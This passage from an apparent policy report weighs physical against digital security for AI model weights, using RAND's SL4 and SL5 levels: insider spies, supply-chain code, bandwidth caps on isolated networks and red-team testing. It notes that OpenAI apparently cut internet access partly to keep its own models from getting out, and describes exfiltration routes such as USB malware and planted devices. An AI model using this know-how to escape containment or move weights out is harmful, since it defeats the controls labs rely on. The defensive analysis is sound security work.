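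OpenAI was mainly trying to keep its own models from getting out, but the same barrier makes it harder for a hacker to get in or send weights out. The testing resembles one of RAND's SL4 measures, in which software inside the protected network keeps trying to contact the internet. Such tests are worth running even on networks that are supposed to be sealed. The US government runs them on many of its classified networks, and one expert told RAND that these networks make unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

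Training without live internet access still falls far short of the completely isolated network RAND describes, where several people must approve anything that leaves. A laboratory also has to move finished models out of the training environment to sell access to them, and the copies that serve customers may then be the easiest to steal.

### Why other weaknesses come first

Guards can't keep flawed code out of a data center, because authorized staff install it themselves. RAND's SL4 measures require an audit of the source code in all hardware, and RAND called network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. It also thought that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review, because it depends on so many other packages. A company would have to secure all of those packages or write its own replacement for the software. At SL5, all software has to come from the company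 itself or an extremely reliable source.

Broad staff access is a second weakness that physical protection does little to fix. A researcher with permission to read the weights can be hundreds of miles from the data hall. At the earlier rate of one potential spy per thousand people, cutting access from 1,000 researchers to 30 lowers the chance of including at least one from 63 percent to 3 percent. The company could reduce that risk without changing the building by giving most researchers a software interface that lets them query the model but not copy the weights.

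Recruiting such a person may be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that a spy can hide whom they work for and invent a cause to suit the target. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down.

Research methods are even harder to protect than weights. In its July 2026 report on the subject, RAND says that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly tripling efficiency each year. A rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements might gain about as much as it would from tripling its chips.

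Participants in that study rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can accidentally give away a method in a conference talk or a casual chat. RAND's main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people know everything. At the highest levels, it adds shielded offices, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A laboratory would probably find the restrictions on daily work harder to accept than the building requirements.

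### What can a slow link stop?

RAND's output limits matter so much because companies that serve customers have to let data out. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month, about the capacity of one dual-layer Blu-ray disc, may leave a completely isolated network by any means, including drives and paper.

At that rate, the 5-terabyte model in the earlier examples would take 100 months to leak, or more than eight years. A 1-terabyte model would take 20 months, and a 15-terabyte model would take 25 years. If a thief compressed the 5-terabyte model to half its size, probably losing some quality, leaking it would still take more than four years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

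For a model of this size, RAND's SL4 limit of about 250 gigabytes a year is stricter than the SL5 limit, which comes to 600 gigabytes. The two limits are equal for a 12-terabyte model. An SL5 network with a permanent outgoing connection would have to meet both.

Slow links protect smaller secrets much less well. The monthly data allowance would cover about 17 million pages of text, more than enough to describe every research method a laboratory has. It could instead cover 12.5 billion tokens of the model's answers, which a rival could use to train a weaker copy.

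The same limit would cripple a service open to the public. Those 12.5 billion tokens are about 4,800 per second, half of what one busy rack produces in the earlier example. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Either view can be right, depending on whether the company sells access to its model.

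### Why the building still can't wait

The eight-year figure is correct only if nobody carries a drive out of the building or connects an extra cable. A drive holding a 5-terabyte copy fits in a pocket, so someone who gets past the guards once can take as much as the link would leak in those eight years. Limits on data output therefore depend on searches, locked racks and the two-person rule.

Physical access defeats other digital defenses too. RAND says that in most cases, someone who can touch a system can get meaningful access to its information, even if the data is encrypted. For example, an intruder can plant a device that waits for an authorized user to enter a password. A USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control costs as little as $180. The TEE.fail attack showed in 2025 that the protections built into current server chips don't solve this problem.

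Better network security also gives attackers more reason to seek physical access. Once a training network has no internet connection, a hacker abroad needs a person or an object to reach it physically. ESET, a security company that RAND cites, identified 17 families of malicious software used over 15 years to reach isolated networks through USB devices, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. OpenAI's decision to cut off internet access may therefore make physical protection more important at its training sites.

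Buildings and vetted staff also take a long time to prepare. RAND advises organizations that might someday need the highest levels of protection to identify and plan for slow items now, including physical infrastructure, staff vetting and supply-chain checks. Adding a shielded floor under the racks of a running hall is harder than tightening access rules or replacing a vulnerable program.

### Today's weakness and tomorrow's

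The two cases mostly apply to different times. A state that wanted a laboratory's weights this month would probably use software, a supplier or a member of staff, and thicker walls would hardly slow it down. But a campus started in January 2027 and built at Abilene's pace would not be complete until June 2029. If the laboratory spends those years auditing its software and reducing access, an unprotected hall could be the easiest remaining way in.

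Chips are the main exception to the claim that buildings take longest, since accelerators that meet the SL5 draft may not arrive until around 2030. But operators replace accelerators every few years and keep buildings for decades.

Digital and physical security work don't compete much for the same people or money. RAND's SL4 measures include a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience of state hackers. At an assumed $400,000 each, the team would cost $40 million a year, less than a tenth of the cost of hardened halls. A company that can afford the halls can easily afford the team, although it may struggle to find the people.

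The conflict is over when to pay for physical protection. If a company never fixes its software or reduces access, most of the money it spends on guards and shielding will be wasted, as the first example showed. But it makes sense to commit early to whatever is hard to change later, such as the layout, the shielded floors and control over who builds the halls. The company can wait until the digital defenses are nearly ready to order rack enclosures and hire most of the guards, allowing about eight months for vetting.

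A company can also test which weakness matters most. RAND calls for testers to attack each independent security layer separately, and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. To test the building, the company could give testers working passwords and the system's design, then see whether they can reach a rack. To test the software, it could let them start at a machine inside the hall. If they get the weights out within a week from there but can't get through the door, the company should spend on software security next.
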